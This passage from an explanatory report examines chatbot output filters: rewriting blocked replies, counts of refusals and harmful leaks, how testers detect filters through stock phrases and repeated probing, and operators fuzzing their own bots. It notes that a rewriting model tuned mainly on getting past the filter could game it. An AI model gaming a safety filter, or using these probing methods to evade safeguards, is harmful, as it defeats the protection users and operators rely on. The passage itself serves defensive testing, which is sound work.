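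The researchers then had a second model write a safer version of each reply that the output filter blocked, and the same filter checked the new version. This reduced the share of exchanges that ended in a block from 9.6 to 0.24 per cent and raised the share of useful replies to 95.0 per cent. Users would have seen 117 of the rewritten replies, and human reviewers judged all of these safe and relevant.

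The same 30 harmful replies reached the user with or without rewriting, because the filter had never flagged them. A test on 5,654 messages from a public collection had a similar result. Rewriting reduced blocks from 4.1 to 0.5 per cent, but 35 harmful replies got through both with and without it. Language models did the grading in that test.

Many of the "useful" rewritten replies were still refusals. The researchers counted a refusal as relevant if it addressed the user's request, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. In a separate review of 109 rewritten replies, 72 were refusals and 37 gave a substantive answer. A relevant refusal is better than a stock error message, but a reader who wanted a book might not find it useful.

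Rewriting can also remove crisis hotlines or other sources of help. The reviewers found this in some rewritten replies about self-harm but couldn't say how often it happened. An operator should check for this separately, since a reply without the hotline could still count as safe and relevant.

Another concern is how the rewriting model was tuned. In the public version, the researchers tuned its instructions using a score based 60 per cent on getting past the filter, 30 per cent on relevance and 10 per cent on a separate measure of harmlessness, with penalties for clearly harmful replies. This score could still favour replies that pass this particular filter without being harmless. The human reviewers found no such problem in the 117 replies from the company's own version, but an operator using this method should have people read a sample regularly.

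The choice of reply affects testers and ordinary users differently. The table applies this to the library bot.

| Library bot's reaction | Evidence for a tester | Effect on an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal in fixed words | A clear sign that something was blocked, easy for a program to count | Knows that the bot won't help, but not why |
| Safe partial answer | Harder to read, because the bot might have answered that way without a filter | Often gets some help, but may not notice what is missing |
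| No reply | Little from one attempt, since the service may be slow, but more after several | Waits, tries again or assumes that the bot is broken |

Partial answers hide a filter less well than they might. Of the 72 refusals in the review, 39 per cent contained "violates our policy" and 38 per cent contained "I can't assist", both of which a tester could search for. Even without such phrases, a tester could compare replies to several versions of a question. Uncertain answers slow this down, but the tester can compensate by asking more often, as with random errors.

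A silent block is worse for ordinary users, who may give up after one missing reply, than for testers, who will soon work out the pattern. BlenderBot 3's change of subject had a similar drawback. Apart from "other", the most common reason people gave for disliking the large model's replies was that they were off topic or ignored the user. The safety system may have produced some of those replies. If so, users were marking down replies that the designers had intended, which would make their feedback misleading to train on.

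For most subjects, the library bot should give a partial answer and say that it has left something out. It could tell the student which novels about slavery are available and explain that it has omitted a graphic description. This reveals a little about the filter, but it gives her a way to continue. A flat refusal makes more sense when even a partial answer could help someone cause serious harm. A calm tone has no downside in either case, although the study of toxic Reddit users couldn't show that the bot's new manner caused the drop in hostility.

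The bot has to hold text back until it has finished rewriting it. In the company's tests, the chosen design added an average of 0.47 seconds to flagged replies only, not counting the time taken by the filter's own checks. An alternative that used a large language model to decide how to handle each reply took 13.8 seconds.

### Attacking one's own bot before release

Operators can fuzz their own bots instead of waiting for the public to find their filters' mistakes. Unlike outsiders, they can see which filter caused a block and what score it gave, they don't risk having their accounts suspended, and they can fix a mistake before it affects anyone. They can also look for false blocks, which trolls rarely report. The library could run thousands of harmless variations of old questions through its bot to find out whether mentioning a particular author or historical event triggers a block.

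The result of a safety test depends heavily on the messages used. Meta tested BlenderBot 3's model without its outside filters, using a fixed set of prepared messages. At least one of three automatic checks flagged 1.1 per cent of its replies to safe messages, compared with 2.8 per cent for the original BlenderBot. On unsafe messages designed to be difficult, the checks flagged 27.8 per cent of the new model's replies and 16.1 per cent of the original's. A test with only safe messages would have made the new model look like a clear improvement. Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that fixed tests can't guarantee safety in every situation, and users did get past the bot's filters after its release.

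Even a perfect result in a large test leaves room for failures. If 10,000 randomly chosen messages produce no failures, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 per cent, or 3 divided by 10,000. A million messages could then produce up to 300 failures. The calculation holds only if future messages resemble the test messages, and trolls deliberately look for messages that don't.

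Fuzzing creates a list of attacks that work, which could leak. The operator can restrict access to the list and fix the worst problems first, and outsiders might well find the same attacks anyway. A more practical problem is that developers may train the filter on the failures and then test it on the same messages, which it will pass even if it has learned nothing that applies to other messages. To avoid this in one of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 attack exchanges from testers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. An operator that fuzzes its own bot should set aside some kinds of attack and use them only for the final test.
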